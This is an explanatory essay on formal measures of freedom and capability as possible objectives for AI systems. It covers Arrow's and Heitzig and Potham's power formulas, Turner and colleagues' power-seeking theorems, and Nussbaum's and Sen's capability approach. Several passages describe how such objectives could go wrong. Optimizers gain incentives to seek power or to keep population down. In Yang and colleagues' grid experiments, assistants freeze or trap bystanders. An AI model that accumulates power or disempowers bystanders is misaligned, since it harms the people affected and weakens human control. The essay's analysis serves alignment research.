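Unchosen options regain some value if people don't yet know what they will want. In 1979 David Kreps studied people who choose a menu now and an item from it later. He showed that if their rankings of menus meet a few conditions, they choose as though they were uncertain about their future tastes. Kenneth Arrow proposed in 1995 to measure freedom this way. As Foster sets it out, the freedom that a set A offers is

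$$U(A)=\sum_j p_j\,\max_{a\in A}u_j(a)$$

where p<sub>j</sub> is the probability that the person will turn out to have taste j, and u<sub>j</sub>(a) is how much she would then value option a. For each taste the formula finds the best option in the set, and then it averages over the tastes.

Suppose Ben will want the bench with probability 0.7 and the kiln with probability 0.3, and getting the machine he wants is worth 1. Access to both machines scores 1, and access to the bench alone scores 0.7. Unlike a count of options, this score doesn't rise with duplicates or worthless options, such as a second bench or a broken kiln.

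The value of Ben's two options depends on when he has to choose. If he must book a machine a week ahead, before he knows what he will want, his best choice is the bench, and the two options together are worth only 0.7. A robot could introduce such a booking rule without removing any machine from his list.

The formula also requires probabilities and values that are hard to obtain. Even someone who knew exactly how Ben ranks menus could not work out the two separately, because an unlikely taste that matters a lot to him can add as much to the total as a likely taste that matters little. And Arrow's formula, like an outcome maximizer, gives the kiln no value if Ben will certainly never want it.

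Counting options is a special case of scoring a set by the expected value of its best option. If nothing is known about a person's tastes, every ranking of the four machines is equally likely. When a machine's value is the number of machines ranked below it plus one, a set of one machine scores 2.5 on average, a set of two scores 3.33 and a set of four scores 4, so only the size of the set matters. Foster takes this as a sign of how unrealistic the assumptions behind counting are. The same assumptions also describe a robot that deliberately uses no information about what people want.

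### Averages over an AI's goals

AI researchers arrived at a very similar formula. The theorems about power that grew out of the work on AUP appear in Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They measure power by averaging how well an agent could do from state s across many reward functions R:

$$\mathbb{E}_R\Big[\max_\pi V_R^\pi(s)\Big]$$

Here V is the expected discounted reward from following policy π. (Their final definition also leaves out the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't affect, and rescales the result.) The formula has the same form as Arrow's measure, with reward functions in place of tastes and the policies available from a state in place of the options in a set. This similarity is an observation about the two formulas, and neither Arrow nor Turner and colleagues set out to prove it.

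The numbers also match. When each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, Turner and colleagues find that an agent stuck in one state has a power of 1/2, and an agent that can choose between two states to stay in has 2/3. With four states to choose from, it would have 4/5. Multiplied by five, these are the scores for one, two and four machines under complete ignorance. On both measures, the second option adds more than the third and fourth together.

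The average attainable utility over a list of n auxiliary goals is another instance, with each goal given probability 1/n. AUP's penalty differs slightly because it takes the size of the change for each goal before averaging. Suppose a robot that could use only the bench and the kiln gave up the kiln for the saw. Its average over four goals, one per machine, would be 0.5 before and after. AUP's penalty would be λ/2, because it counts both the loss and the gain.

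Any such average depends on which goals it includes. Turner and colleagues note that if the only goal is being shut down, an agent has the most power when it is shut down. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes more generally that without substantive information about an agent's final goals, its options cannot always be ranked by power.

### The axioms behind individual power

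Heitzig and Potham wanted to score a person's capabilities without using probabilities of future tastes, while accounting for how reliably the person can reach each goal. Like Pattanaik and Xu, they began with axioms. Their score, individual power (I), combines the person's goal-attainment capabilities (C), each between 0 and 1.

| Axiom | What it requires | What it adds to the formula |
|---|---|---|
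| Neutrality | Only the levels of C matter, not which goals have them | Every goal gets the same treatment |
| Continuity and strict increase | Small changes in C have small effects, and any increase raises the score | No jumps, and no goal that doesn't count |
| Independence | If a goal has the same C in two situations, that level doesn't affect which one scores higher | A sum with one term per goal |
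| Unreachable goals | Adding a goal with C = 0 changes nothing | Such goals contribute zero |
| Reliability preference | Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises the score | Terms that grow faster and faster as C rises |
| Delay invariance | Discounting every C by the same factor doesn't change which situation scores higher | Each term is a power of C |
| Composition | The scores for two unconnected parts of life add up | A logarithm |

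The first four axioms imply that the score has the form F(Σ f(C)) for some increasing functions f and F. The function f turns each capability into a contribution, and F turns the sum of these contributions into a score. In 2010, Foster wondered whether a similar result might hold for sets to which an option can belong partly. Heitzig and Potham's capabilities form such a set, where C is the degree to which a goal is open to someone.

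The next two axioms determine the shape of f. Reliability preference makes it curve upwards, so that one goal at 0.9 and another at 0.1 count for more than two at 0.5. Delay invariance requires that halving every C, for example, never reverses a comparison between two sums. This holds if halving C always multiplies f(C) by the same factor, as it does when f is a power of C. Logarithms and negative powers would also preserve the order, but they are undefined at zero, which is the value of C for goals that are out of reach. That leaves C<sup>ζ</sup>, where the exponent ζ (zeta) must be greater than 1 for f to curve upwards.

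Composition settles F. Suppose Ana chooses between two machines by day and four choirs by night, and neither choice affects the other. A combined goal might be to use the kiln and sing in the second choir, and her chance of attaining it is the product of the two separate chances. Adding up over all the combinations gives

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j}(C_iC_j)^\zeta=\Big(\sum_i C_i^\zeta\Big)\Big(\sum_j C_j^\zeta\Big)$$

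so the totals for day and night multiply. The axiom says that the scores must add, and a logarithm turns multiplication into addition. With base 2, so that the unit is bits, the result is

$$I=\log_2\sum_g C(g)^\zeta$$

If Ana is certain to get whatever she chooses, she has 1 bit by day, 2 bits by night and 3 bits in all, which matches her eight combinations.

When every C is 0 or 1, the exponent makes no difference and I is the logarithm of a count. The formula therefore extends Pattanaik and Xu's rule to uncertain options, with neutrality in the role that anonymity had. The objections to their rule still apply. A goal that nobody would want counts as much as one that people live for, and whether a second kiln raises the score depends on whether the designer lists it as a separate goal.

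To address worthless goals, Heitzig and Potham suggest replacing the plain sum with an average weighted by the robot's changing beliefs about what a person wants. This gives up neutrality and brings the formula close to Arrow's. If ζ were 1 and people always acted optimally, the weighted average would be Arrow's measure for tastes that value a goal at either 1 or 0. With this weighting, the robot would also need to learn what people want, which the plain version was designed to avoid.

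### What the score does with uncertain options

In the workshop, where every option is certain, individual power gives the same figures as empowerment. Reassigning raises Ana's score from 1 bit to 2 and lowers Ben's from 1 to 0. Each doubling of the sum adds one bit, so a fifth machine would add only about 0.32 bits to Ana's score. The logarithm doesn't change which of two situations is better for Ana, since the larger sum always has the larger logarithm, but it does matter when the robot combines her score with Ben's.

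Now suppose both of Ben's machines are unreliable, and whichever one he goes to works only half the time. With ζ at 2, his score is

$$\log_2\left(0.5^2+0.5^2\right)=\log_2 0.5=-1\text{ bit}$$

This is lower than the 0 bits he would have with a single machine that always worked. A robot that could either leave him with two unreliable machines or give him a reliable one would do the latter. Average attainable utility treats the two options as equally good, since 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 + 0.

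Negative scores don't arise in the full theory, because Heitzig and Potham require that at least one possible goal already holds in every state of the world. That goal has a C of 1, so the sum is at least 1 and the score is at least 0. The workshop figures leave out such goals. Including one in each case would give Ben about 1.58 bits with two reliable machines and 0.58 bits with two unreliable ones.

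The phrase "a choice between two coin tosses" can also mean choosing which of two coins to toss, where each coin has its own two possible outcomes. Heitzig and Potham (2025) considered this case in an earlier version of the theory, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. The person then has four possible goals, each achievable with probability one half, so the score is log<sub>2</sub>(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits. That is still one bit less than the score for a choice between two certain outcomes.

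The axioms require only that ζ be greater than 1. To argue for 2, Heitzig and Potham compare three people who face the same k possible outcomes. The first can bring about any of them, so she has log<sub>2</sub> k bits. The second gets the same outcome whatever she does, so she has 0 bits. For the third, the outcome is random whatever she does, with all k equally likely, so each C is 1/k and her score is (1 − ζ) log<sub>2</sub> k. They suggest that her position is the opposite of the first person's, because chance alone determines her outcome. Her score should then be as far below zero as the first person's is above it, which happens only if ζ is 2.

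This argument is neat but not compelling, since it isn't clear why being at the mercy of chance should be worse than having no alternative, or worse by exactly that much. The choice of ζ has large effects. It takes a hundred goals with a C of 0.1 to equal one certain goal when ζ is 2, but about thirty-two when ζ is 1.5.

The formula also counts the ability to achieve goals together only if the list includes that combination as a goal. The poor single parent who can either take a demanding job or look after her children properly, but not both, has a C of 1 for each. So does a parent who can do both. If these are the only two goals on the list, each parent scores 1 bit. If "do both" is added as a third goal, the second parent scores log<sub>2</sub> 3, or about 1.58 bits, and the first still scores 1.

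### Can one capability make up for another?

If the robot swaps Ben's kiln for the saw, his score stays at 1 bit. Neutrality guarantees this for any two goals, so the score would also stay the same if he lost the ability to see a doctor and gained the ability to use a press.

As Robeyns (2017) explains in *Critiques and Debates*, a chapter on disputes within the capability approach, Nussbaum holds that justice entitles every person to a threshold level of each of ten central capabilities, and that a society cannot make up for leaving someone below one threshold by giving her more of something else. Sometimes a society can't bring everyone up to every threshold. For example, a family may be so poor that its children have to work to eat and can't go to school. Nussbaum calls such choices tragic because even the better option denies someone what she is owed. Recognizing this is supposed to make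 people look for a way out, such as schools with flexible hours and a free midday meal. A robot that judged options only by a total score would count the better option as a success and have no reason to look for a way out.

She would clearly reject neutrality, since reading and polluting a river are not equally valuable. But restricting the list of goals to her ten wouldn't be enough. Suppose someone has nine of the central capabilities at a level of 0.9 and the tenth at 0.5. With ζ at 2, the sum is 9 × 0.81 + 0.25 = 7.54. If that person lost the tenth completely, raising the other nine to 0.92 would more than make up for the loss in the sum.

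Any continuous and strictly increasing score allows some trade-offs of this kind. If any gain raises the score and small losses lower it only slightly, a gain in one capability can always outweigh a small enough loss in another. So Nussbaum would have to reject continuity as well, at least for people below a threshold. Continuity is therefore a disputed moral assumption, which is easy to overlook because it looks like a technical convenience.

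Reliability preference conflicts with her view even more sharply. Suppose a woman's capability to eat properly is 0.3 and her capability to go to concerts is 0.7. If the robot shifts 0.2 from food to concerts, the sum of squares rises from 0.09 + 0.49 = 0.58 to 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82, and her score rises by half a bit. Under this axiom, concentrating capability on what a person can already do well raises the score. Between people, however, Heitzig and Potham count transfers from the powerful to the less powerful as improvements.

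A designer could avoid this by setting ζ below 1, which would favour raising the weakest capability. But then two goals with a 0.5 chance of success each would score higher than one certain goal, so the robot would prefer giving people many unreliable options to giving them a few reliable ones. The exponent sets how the score treats both risk and imbalance between different parts of a life, and there is no reason to expect one number to suit both.

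### Leaving some comparisons open

Sen has a different objection, which applies before the first axiom. A score in bits ranks every pair of situations, and Sen doubts that anyone can or should rank them all. According to Robeyns, Sen refuses to endorse one list of capabilities for all purposes and wants the people affected by a policy to decide, through public discussion, which ones matter. They may agree on some comparisons without agreeing on exact weights. A partial ordering ranks only the pairs on which all reasonable views agree.

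In the workshop, anyone who gives each machine positive weight will agree that reassigning expands Ana's options and reduces Ben's. They may disagree about swapping the kiln for the saw, and in that case a partial ordering leaves the two alternatives unranked.

In *Notes on Effective Freedom*, Foster (1993) applied the same idea to uncertain tastes. One set offers at least as much effective freedom as another if, for every taste the person might turn out to have, its best option is at least as good. His example is a woman who wants dancing in a film on some nights and fighting on others. She ranks four films in opposite orders on the two kinds of night, so no film is better than another on both. Yet her favourite dance film and her favourite fight film together offer more effective freedom than the two films ranked in between, because they include the best film for either mood. Sen proposed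 a stricter rule that cannot rank these two pairs, because it requires a single option in one set to be at least as good as everything in the other for every taste.

How many comparisons a partial ordering leaves undecided depends on what people agree about. In one of Sen's rankings for a person with known tastes, one set of options ranks above another if each option in the second can be paired with a different option in the first that is at least as good. Foster reports that when the person has a strict order of preference over five options, this rule leaves only about 15% of comparisons undecided. If the ranking must hold for all possible tastes, one set ranks above another only if it contains every option in the other.

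Arrow thought that a measure of freedom had to rank everything to be of practical use. This worry seems more pressing for a robot, which has to choose an action even if that means doing nothing. But a robot with a partial ordering can still rule out actions that are worse on every view, and it can ask when the ordering leaves a comparison open. If it uses Arrow's formula, it can repeat the calculation with many different probabilities and see whether the answer changes. Foster shows that a comparison holds for all possible probabilities exactly when effective freedom supports it. A single score doesn't show whether a comparison holds for all probabilities or would change if someone's guess at them were slightly different.

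### The demand for an index

The philosopher Thomas Pogge and other critics criticize capability theorists from the opposite side. They argue that institutions need to know who is worse off overall and can't determine this from a list of separate capabilities, which is often called the indexing problem. If one citizen is in poor health but well educated and another is healthy but can't read, officials with a limited budget must decide whose claim is stronger. Pogge argued in 2002 that a public standard of justice has to settle such questions in a way citizens can check, and that a standard based on resources does this better. Thresholds don't remove the problem, because officials still have to compare shortfalls when they can't eliminate all of them.

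Heitzig and Potham do supply an index, and any two people who accept their list of goals and their model of human behaviour will calculate the same result. The indexing critics should have no objection to continuity or to a complete ranking, since they are asking for such a ranking. They would object to neutrality, because giving every goal equal weight is still a choice of weights. A citizen who lost her access to a doctor could fairly ask why it counted for no more than access to a press. Heitzig and Potham chose equal weights to avoid judging what matters to people, but that would not be much of an answer to her.

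Relative reachability, Turner's non-obstruction test and London and Heidari's floors under each basic capability don't let gains offset losses, so they don't need the index. A designer could combine such floors with individual power. The robot would first keep every central capability above its threshold, then use the score only to compare the remaining options. She would need a list of central capabilities, such as Nussbaum's, and a threshold for each. She would also face Pogge's question again, because she would need to tell the robot what to do when it can keep Ben above one threshold only by letting him fall below another.

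## Weighing one agent's capabilities against another's

Once each person has a score, the workshop robot still has to decide between Ana and Ben. Reassigning the machines raises Ana's score and lowers Ben's, and whether that is an improvement depends on the rule used to combine the two scores.

| Rule | Do nothing | Reassign | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every machine each person can use | 2 + 2 = 4 | 4 + 1 = 5 | reassign |
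| Add up individual power in bits | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 0 = 2 | tie |
| Aggregate power, P | 0 | −0.32 | do nothing |

If we count machines, every opportunity has equal weight, so Ana's gain of two outweighs Ben's loss of one. If we measure in bits, the doubling of Ana's options exactly offsets the halving of Ben's. Heitzig and Potham's measure, aggregate power, gives the most weight to whoever has the least.

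### Aggregate power

Their formula is

$$P=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

where I<sub>h</sub> is the individual power of person h, and ξ (xi) sets how strongly the formula favours people with little power. Each person contributes a term that shrinks as her power grows, and the minus sign turns a small sum into a high score. In the 2025 version of the theory, Heitzig and Potham set ξ to 1. A person who is certain to attain any of n goals then contributes exactly 1/n, which makes the workshop easy to calculate:

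$$\text{do nothing: } -\log_2\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac12\right)=0\qquad\text{reassign: } -\log_2\left(\tfrac14+1\right)\approx-0.32$$

With only the bench, Ben contributes four times as much to the sum as Ana does with four machines, so a robot trying to raise P will usually help Ben first.

Among people who have more options, the formula allows trades. If Ana and Ben each had four options, the robot could take one from Ben in return for giving Ana two, since 1/3 + 1/6 equals 1/4 + 1/4. If both had many options but Ana had twice as many as Ben, she would need about five new ones to make up for his losing one.

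The formula also affects how a robot would share resources. When two people gain power from resources in the same way, the robot will usually split them equally. But people's conversion factors can differ. Suppose the robot has 100 units of money, and one person turns each unit into one option while another turns it into half an option. A robot that maximized the total number of options would give everything to the first person. With ξ at 1, a robot that maximized P would give the first person 41 units and the second 59, which leaves them with about 41 and 29 options. As ξ rises, the split moves closer to 33 and 67, which would give them equal options.

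### The axioms behind the formula

Heitzig and Potham derived P from nine axioms. Several carry over from the axioms for individual power, with people in place of goals. Neutrality, continuity and independence again imply a sum, here with one term per person.

Delay invariance carries over too. Measured in bits, discounting everyone's capabilities by the same factor takes the same amount of power from each person, and only three kinds of term keep the order of situations unchanged when that happens:

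$$2^{\xi I}\qquad\qquad I\qquad\qquad -2^{-\xi I}$$

The three rules in the workshop table are examples of these. When every goal is certain and ξ is 1, 2<sup>I</sup> is the number of machines a person can use. So the axioms so far are consistent with all three verdicts about Ben's kiln.

An axiom that Heitzig and Potham call "disempowerment focus" rules out the other two. It requires that adding a person with unlimited power leave P unchanged. If the robot counted machines or added bits, such a person would make the total infinite. Two other axioms support the same choice. Inequality aversion requires P to rise when power passes from a more powerful person to a less powerful one, as long as the recipient doesn't end up with more than the giver. Limited trade-off requires that some losses to one person can't be offset by any gain to an equally powerful person. The logarithm comes from the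 composition axiom, as it does for individual power.

Heitzig and Potham chose these axioms because of the behaviour they would produce. Their main worry is that people will lose power to AI, so they ask for strong inequality aversion. Someone who thinks the robot should reassign the machines will reject disempowerment focus and the two axioms that support it, and she can do so without making a mathematical error.

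### Taking away someone's last choice

With ξ at 1, no number of machines for Ana could justify taking the kiln from Ben. Before the change, the two of them contribute 1 in total. Afterwards Ben alone contributes 1, and Ana adds something more even if she can use a million machines, so the total rises. Heitzig and Potham prove more generally that reducing one person from 1 bit to 0 always lowers P if the only people who gain are at most 2<sup>ξ</sup> − 1 others who started with 1 bit each. That limit is one person when ξ is 1, three when it is 2 and seven when it is 3.

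They defend this protection by appealing to minimal individual rights, the idea that each person should have the final say over at least some matters, whatever others would prefer. Nussbaum's version of the capability approach has a similar motive. She treats each person as an end, not merely as a means to the ends of others, and in *Creating Capabilities* (2011) she asks what opportunities each person has, not only what the total or average is. The protection also has a practical advantage, because a robot may greatly overestimate how much Ana would gain. Under P, even an absurdly high estimate for one person can't outweigh somebody else's last choice.

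The protection looks less attractive when a person's last choice is trivial. The formula doesn't account for what the options are, so if Ana and Ben had two hobbies each and nothing else, the robot would refuse to take away one of Ben's to give Ana an education and a career. The protection also depends on which goals are listed. If we give each person the extra goal that the full theory requires, one that already holds, losing the kiln takes Ben from 1.58 bits to 1, so he no longer loses his last bit. The robot would still leave him the kiln if it had four machines to give Ana, but not if it had six.

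The protection also fails when many people gain a little. Suppose some people have 100 options each, and the robot can give each of them one more by taking away Ben's last choice. With ξ at 1, his loss adds 0.5 to the sum and each gain subtracts about 0.0001, so P rises if more than 5,050 people gain. Setting ξ to 2 raises that threshold to about 381,000 but doesn't remove it.

### Many small gains against one large loss

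Philosophers and economists have argued for decades about whether many small gains can outweigh one large loss. In *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*, Sakamoto (2025) quotes the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's well-known case. Jones is trapped under equipment in a television station's transmitter room and is getting extremely painful shocks. To free him, the station would have to interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks the station should free him however many people are watching. A robot that maximized P would leave Jones there if the audience were large enough.

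This problem affects any theory that adds up benefits and gives those of the worse off a larger but finite weight, as Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne point out in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*. *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices* (2010), by Fleurbaey and Tungodden, shows why it is hard to fix. Suppose someone insists that tiny gains to the well-off can never justify a much larger sacrifice by the worst-off person. Suppose she also accepts replication invariance, which means that copying the whole population doesn't change which of two situations is better. She must then give the worst-off person full priority, even when a tiny gain for that person means large losses for any number of others.

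One could give up replication invariance, the requirement that a ranking stay the same when everyone is copied the same number of times. Fleurbaey and colleagues describe a rule that gives the best-off person's benefits a weight of 1, the next person's 2, the next 4, and so on, so the worst-off person's weight is larger than everyone else's combined. For two people, the rule ranks benefits of 3 and 10 above benefits of 5 and 5, because the weighted totals are 16 and 15. With two copies of each person, the totals are 66 and 75, so the ranking flips. A robot that used this rule to run two identical workshops could reach one decision for each workshop separately and the opposite decision for both together.

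Sakamoto found a conflict that arises even without replication invariance. Suppose a designer believes that a large gain to one poor person outweighs a tiny loss to any number of rich people. She also believes that one person's small loss is worth accepting if some fixed number of people, say three, gain enough. Suppose there are six poor people and 198 rich ones. The robot raises each poor person in turn by 10 units, and each time every rich person loses 1. Each poor person is now up 10 units and each rich person is down 6. The robot then takes 1 unit from a poor person to give three rich people 5 units each. It does this eleven times to every poor person, choosing three new rich people each time. Everyone ends up 1 unit worse off than at the start, although the designer approved of every step.

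Sakamoto shows that the designer can avoid this conflict by requiring a large enough share of the population to gain, instead of a fixed number, but must then give up replication invariance. Most people would probably find any of these positions uncomfortable. *The tyranny puzzle in welfare economics* (Cowell, Fleurbaey and Tungodden, 2010), a questionnaire study, found that a majority of participants objected both to sacrificing the worst-off for many small gains and to giving them absolute priority.

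An AI may be able to avoid these results, because they apply to rankings that look only at how much each person ends up with. London and Heidari's conditions compare what a person had before an interaction with what she has afterwards. A rule that forbids a robot to take anyone's last choice also makes this comparison, so it can protect Ben from being outweighed by any number of people without requiring the robot to use all its resources on whoever is worst off. The rule would not help when every available action, including doing nothing, takes somebody's last choice.

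### Assistants that serve one user

The workshop robot looks after both Ana and Ben, but most AI assistants work for one person and also affect others. For example, a manager's scheduling assistant might keep reserving the best meeting rooms, leaving none of them for other teams. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies how often such assistants reduce a bystander's influence.

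They measured this with a variant of empowerment that assumes a given way of acting instead of the most informative one. The bystander disempowerment that an assistant causes is

$$D_B=J_B(\text{reference assistant})-J_B(\text{trained assistant})$$

where J<sub>B</sub> is the bystander's empowerment added up over an episode, with later steps discounted. If D<sub>B</sub> is positive, the bystander has less influence than she would have had with the reference assistant, which acts at random.

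Yang and colleagues also proved a condition under which this happens. Suppose the trained assistant makes ten more choices than the reference assistant that help the user but take at least 0.2 bits each from the bystander. Those choices take at least 2 bits from her in total, so she loses overall if she gains less than 2 bits from everything else the assistant does differently. The theorem mostly adds up gains and losses, and experiments are needed to find out how often assistants make such choices.

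The researchers built a set of small simulated worlds called Disempower-Grid. Each is a five-by-five grid with walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander take the shortest path to their own goal squares, and when one of them arrives, a new goal appears elsewhere. The researchers generated 400 random layouts, 100 for each of four sets of powers the assistant could have. In every layout, they trained one assistant to maximize the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help her reach it. Neither objective included the bystander. The table gives the percentage of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

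| What the assistant can do | Maximizes user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives gave similar results when the assistant could move only nearby boxes. The difference was statistically significant only in the last two rows. Giving the assistant more power didn't always leave the bystander worse off. Yang and colleagues suspect that an assistant that can move any box gets in the bystander's way less often because it has more ways to help the user.

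The power to freeze the bystander for three steps had opposite effects under the two objectives. An assistant that helped the user reach an inferred goal froze the bystander whenever she tried to move near the user. According to Yang and colleagues, it did this because her movements interfered with the user's progress. The other assistant calculated the user's empowerment by assuming the bystander would move at random. This calculation already allowed for her movements, so the assistant had less to gain from stopping them.

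The 27% is therefore less reassuring than it looks. The assistant that maximized empowerment gave no weight to the bystander, and it may have left her alone only because its calculation couldn't capture the benefit of freezing her. A more accurate calculation of the user's empowerment might restore the incentive to freeze her.

Assistants also disempowered bystanders in ways other than freezing. One assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another built a narrow passage out of boxes and stayed in it. In one layout the bystander began in a corner behind a box, and the assistant never moved the box because the user's goal never appeared there.

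The last case counts as disempowerment only because the reference assistant acts at random and sometimes frees the bystander by accident. If the reference assistant did nothing, leaving the box alone would not count as disempowering her. The percentages also depend on how the researchers made the layouts, which started the user in places where boxes could trap her. They show that assistants can easily harm bystanders without being told to, but not how often real assistants do so.

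In a further experiment, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They used 110 new layouts, in which a person had to pick up a key before entering her goal. An assistant that considered only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also reached her goals more often, but the user reached hers less often.

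This joint objective is the rule that adds up bits, under which the workshop robot has no preference between Ana and Ben. P would give more weight to whichever person had less influence, so it might protect trapped bystanders better, though users might lose more. Yang and colleagues didn't test such a rule. They note that nobody has a correct set of weights for users and bystanders, and that with many bystanders an assistant would need to know what each one can do.

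### When the number of people changes

Suppose a third person, Cleo, joins the workshop and can use two machines. She takes nothing from Ana or Ben, and she has as much power as either of them. Yet P falls:

$$-\log_2\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac12+\tfrac12\right)\approx-0.58$$

Every newcomer with limited power lowers P by adding to the sum. Cleo would have to raise Ana and Ben from two machines each to four each to make up for her arrival. A robot that could influence how many people there are would therefore have a reason to keep the number down, even though the formula is meant to protect people.

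Deaths are just as hard to handle. If the robot counts only the living, Ben's death raises P from 0 to 1. Heitzig and Potham's model has a fixed set of people, so Ben would stay in the sum after he died. But at least one of his possible goals always holds, so he would still have at least 0 bits, as much as a living person with no choices.

A designer could divide the sum by the number of people before taking the logarithm. Dividing never changes the ranking when the population is fixed, and Cleo's arrival would leave the score unchanged. But it would violate disempowerment focus, because a newcomer with unlimited power would raise the average. And if the dead were no longer counted, the death of anyone with less power than average would still count as an improvement.

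Future people make the choice more pressing. If the designer leaves them out, the robot can use up what they will need without lowering its score. If she includes a thousand future people with two options each, they contribute 500 to the sum, while Ana and Ben contribute 1. Unless the robot discounts later power, it would take away Ana's and Ben's last choices to give each future person a third option. Heitzig and Potham expect large settings to raise problems of population ethics, as theories of welfare do, and don't try to solve them.

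### Groups, firms, AI systems and animals

P counts only individuals, so it can understate what people are able to do together. Suppose Ana and Ben could sing a duet this evening, but the duet is only one of ten goals that Ben might have. Heitzig and Potham average over other people's possible goals, so Ana's capability to sing the duet is 0.1. With the exponent ζ set to 2, this adds only 0.01 to the sum used to calculate her individual power. A robot could therefore make the duet impossible while barely lowering P, even though the pair could sing it whenever both wanted to. Strikes, elections and orchestras also depend on what people can do together.

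Heitzig and Potham mention that a designer could give every group its own power score and include all of these in P. This wouldn't change the verdict in the workshop, because Ana and Ben together have four combinations of machines to choose from both before and after the reassignment, so the pair adds 1/4 to the sum either way. In larger populations, groups would dominate the sum, because ten people can form 1,013 groups of two or more. Some of those groups would also want power over their own members. D'Amato's *Human Capabilities and Collectivist Justice* defends a version of the capability approach that defers more to collective self-determination at the expense of some individual freedom. If a community gained the power to restrict Ben, the sum would weigh that gain against his loss.

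Including firms in the sum is risky because they are easier to create than people. A large company with a thousand options would add only 0.001, so the robot would almost ignore it. But a shell company that could do only one thing would add 1, as much as a person with no choices. Anyone who registered a thousand shell companies could direct most of the robot's efforts to them.

Copies of an AI system would cause the same problem, and they are even easier to make. Counting only humans avoids this, but then the robot's own power is neither rewarded nor penalized. Heitzig and Potham warn that a robot might gain more power than the people it helps, for instance by doing research whose results only it can understand. But P would fall only if the robot's gain left people with less power than before.

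Nussbaum has extended her approach to sentient animals, and Klassen and colleagues' truck already took account of a beaver and a raccoon. In P, animals would weigh heavily because they are numerous and tend to have short lists of possible goals. Twenty thousand hens with two options each would add 10,000 to the sum. Even a hen with everything a hen could want might have only 3 bits, and the robot would treat her as badly off compared with a person who has 10. Nussbaum judges an animal by the life characteristic of its species, so a designer following her would have to compare each animal's power with what is possible for its kind. That wouldn't settle conflicts such as the one between a predator's ability to hunt and its prey's ability to stay alive.

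### The ability to harm others

Some capabilities are abilities to reduce what other people can do. Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, objects to Sen's general appeal to freedom partly because some freedoms limit others and some are "positively bad". P still counts these capabilities. Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to tend not to give people the means to harm others, because its objective penalizes inequality, but they leave people's power over one another to later research.

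The workshop suggests that this reluctance has limits. Suppose the robot can give Ana a padlock for the kiln. She could then attain three goals: use the bench, use the kiln, or lock Ben out. If the robot regards the three as equally likely, Ben's capability to use the kiln falls from 1 to 2/3. With ζ at 2 and ξ at 1, the new score is

$$-\log_2\left(\frac13+\frac{1}{1+(2/3)^2}\right)\approx-0.04$$

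This is slightly below the original 0, so the robot keeps the padlock. But if it thought Ana was less than about 29% likely to lock Ben out, it would give her the padlock, because her new option would outweigh the risk to him. Ben could then use the kiln only as long as Ana let him.

Li and Lorini, in *Reasoning about Welfare-Affecting Capabilities in Concurrent Games*, call a group a danger to someone if it has a strategy that would harm her, however unlikely it is to use it. In their example, a robot wants to reach either of two charging stations. The stations are in separate rooms, and a different robot guards each room. Neither guard can keep the first robot from charging if the other lets it through, but together they can shut it out for good, so only the pair is a danger to it. By this definition, Ana with the padlock is a danger to Ben even if she would never use it.

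A robot that refused to create any danger would be little use, since almost any tool can hurt somebody. A designer could instead remove "Ben is locked out" from the goals for which Ana gets credit. The padlock would then add nothing to her score, and the robot would withhold it if there was any chance she would use it against Ben. But if Ana were responsible for workshop safety, she might sometimes need to keep people away from a hot kiln, and the robot would have no reason to give her the padlock.

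## Choosing which goals count

In the padlock example, a designer could change the robot's decision by removing one goal from its list. The original decision about Ana and Ben depends just as much on the list. Every score so far is based on a list of four goals, one for each machine. The table gives aggregate power, P, for that list and two others, with ξ set to 1.

| Goals on the list | Do nothing | Reassign | Better option |
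|---|---|---|---|
| bench, kiln, saw, press | 0 | −0.32 | do nothing |
| bench, saw, press | −1 | −0.42 | reassign |
| four ways of using the bench, kiln, saw, press | 1.32 | 1.35 | reassign |

If the kiln is not on the list, Ben loses nothing, because the bench was the only listed machine he could use. Ana goes from one listed machine to three, so reassigning is clearly better.

The third list is more troubling because it leaves nothing out. The designer has merely counted carving, gluing, sanding and painting at the bench as four goals instead of one. Ben now goes from five goals to four, so the kiln no longer counts as his last choice in the formula, and Ana goes from five to seven. The sum behind P falls from 1/5 + 1/5 = 0.4 to 1/7 + 1/4 ≈ 0.393, and a smaller sum means a higher score. With three ways of using the bench, the two options would tie. But if the list also counts firing pots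 and firing tiles separately, doing nothing wins again, by 1.58 to 1.42.

The workshop is the same in all these cases, so whoever writes the list can decide Ben's case without changing the formula. Capability theorists have argued for decades about who should write such a list and how.

### Nussbaum's ten capabilities

Nussbaum asks what a person must be able to do and be in order to live a life worthy of human dignity. Her answer is a list of ten central capabilities.

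| Capability | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Life | Living to a normal age |
| Bodily health | Good health, food and shelter |
| Bodily integrity | Moving about freely, safety from assault, choice in sex and reproduction |
| Senses, imagination and thought | Thinking and creating, with an adequate education and free expression |
| Emotions | Loving, grieving and forming attachments without being stunted by fear |
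| Practical reason | Forming a view of the good and planning one's own life |
| Affiliation | Living with others and having their respect as an equal |
| Other species | Living with concern for animals, plants and nature |
| Play | Laughing and enjoying recreation |
| Control over one's environment | Taking part in politics, owning property, seeking work on equal terms |

Nussbaum offers the list, with its thresholds, for political purposes only. People with different religions and philosophies can each accept it for their own reasons, and she deliberately avoids giving a complete account of what makes life good. The items are abstract so that each country can fill in the details. A law on free speech that suits Germany, for example, might be too restrictive for the United States. She has revised the list before and expects to do so again.

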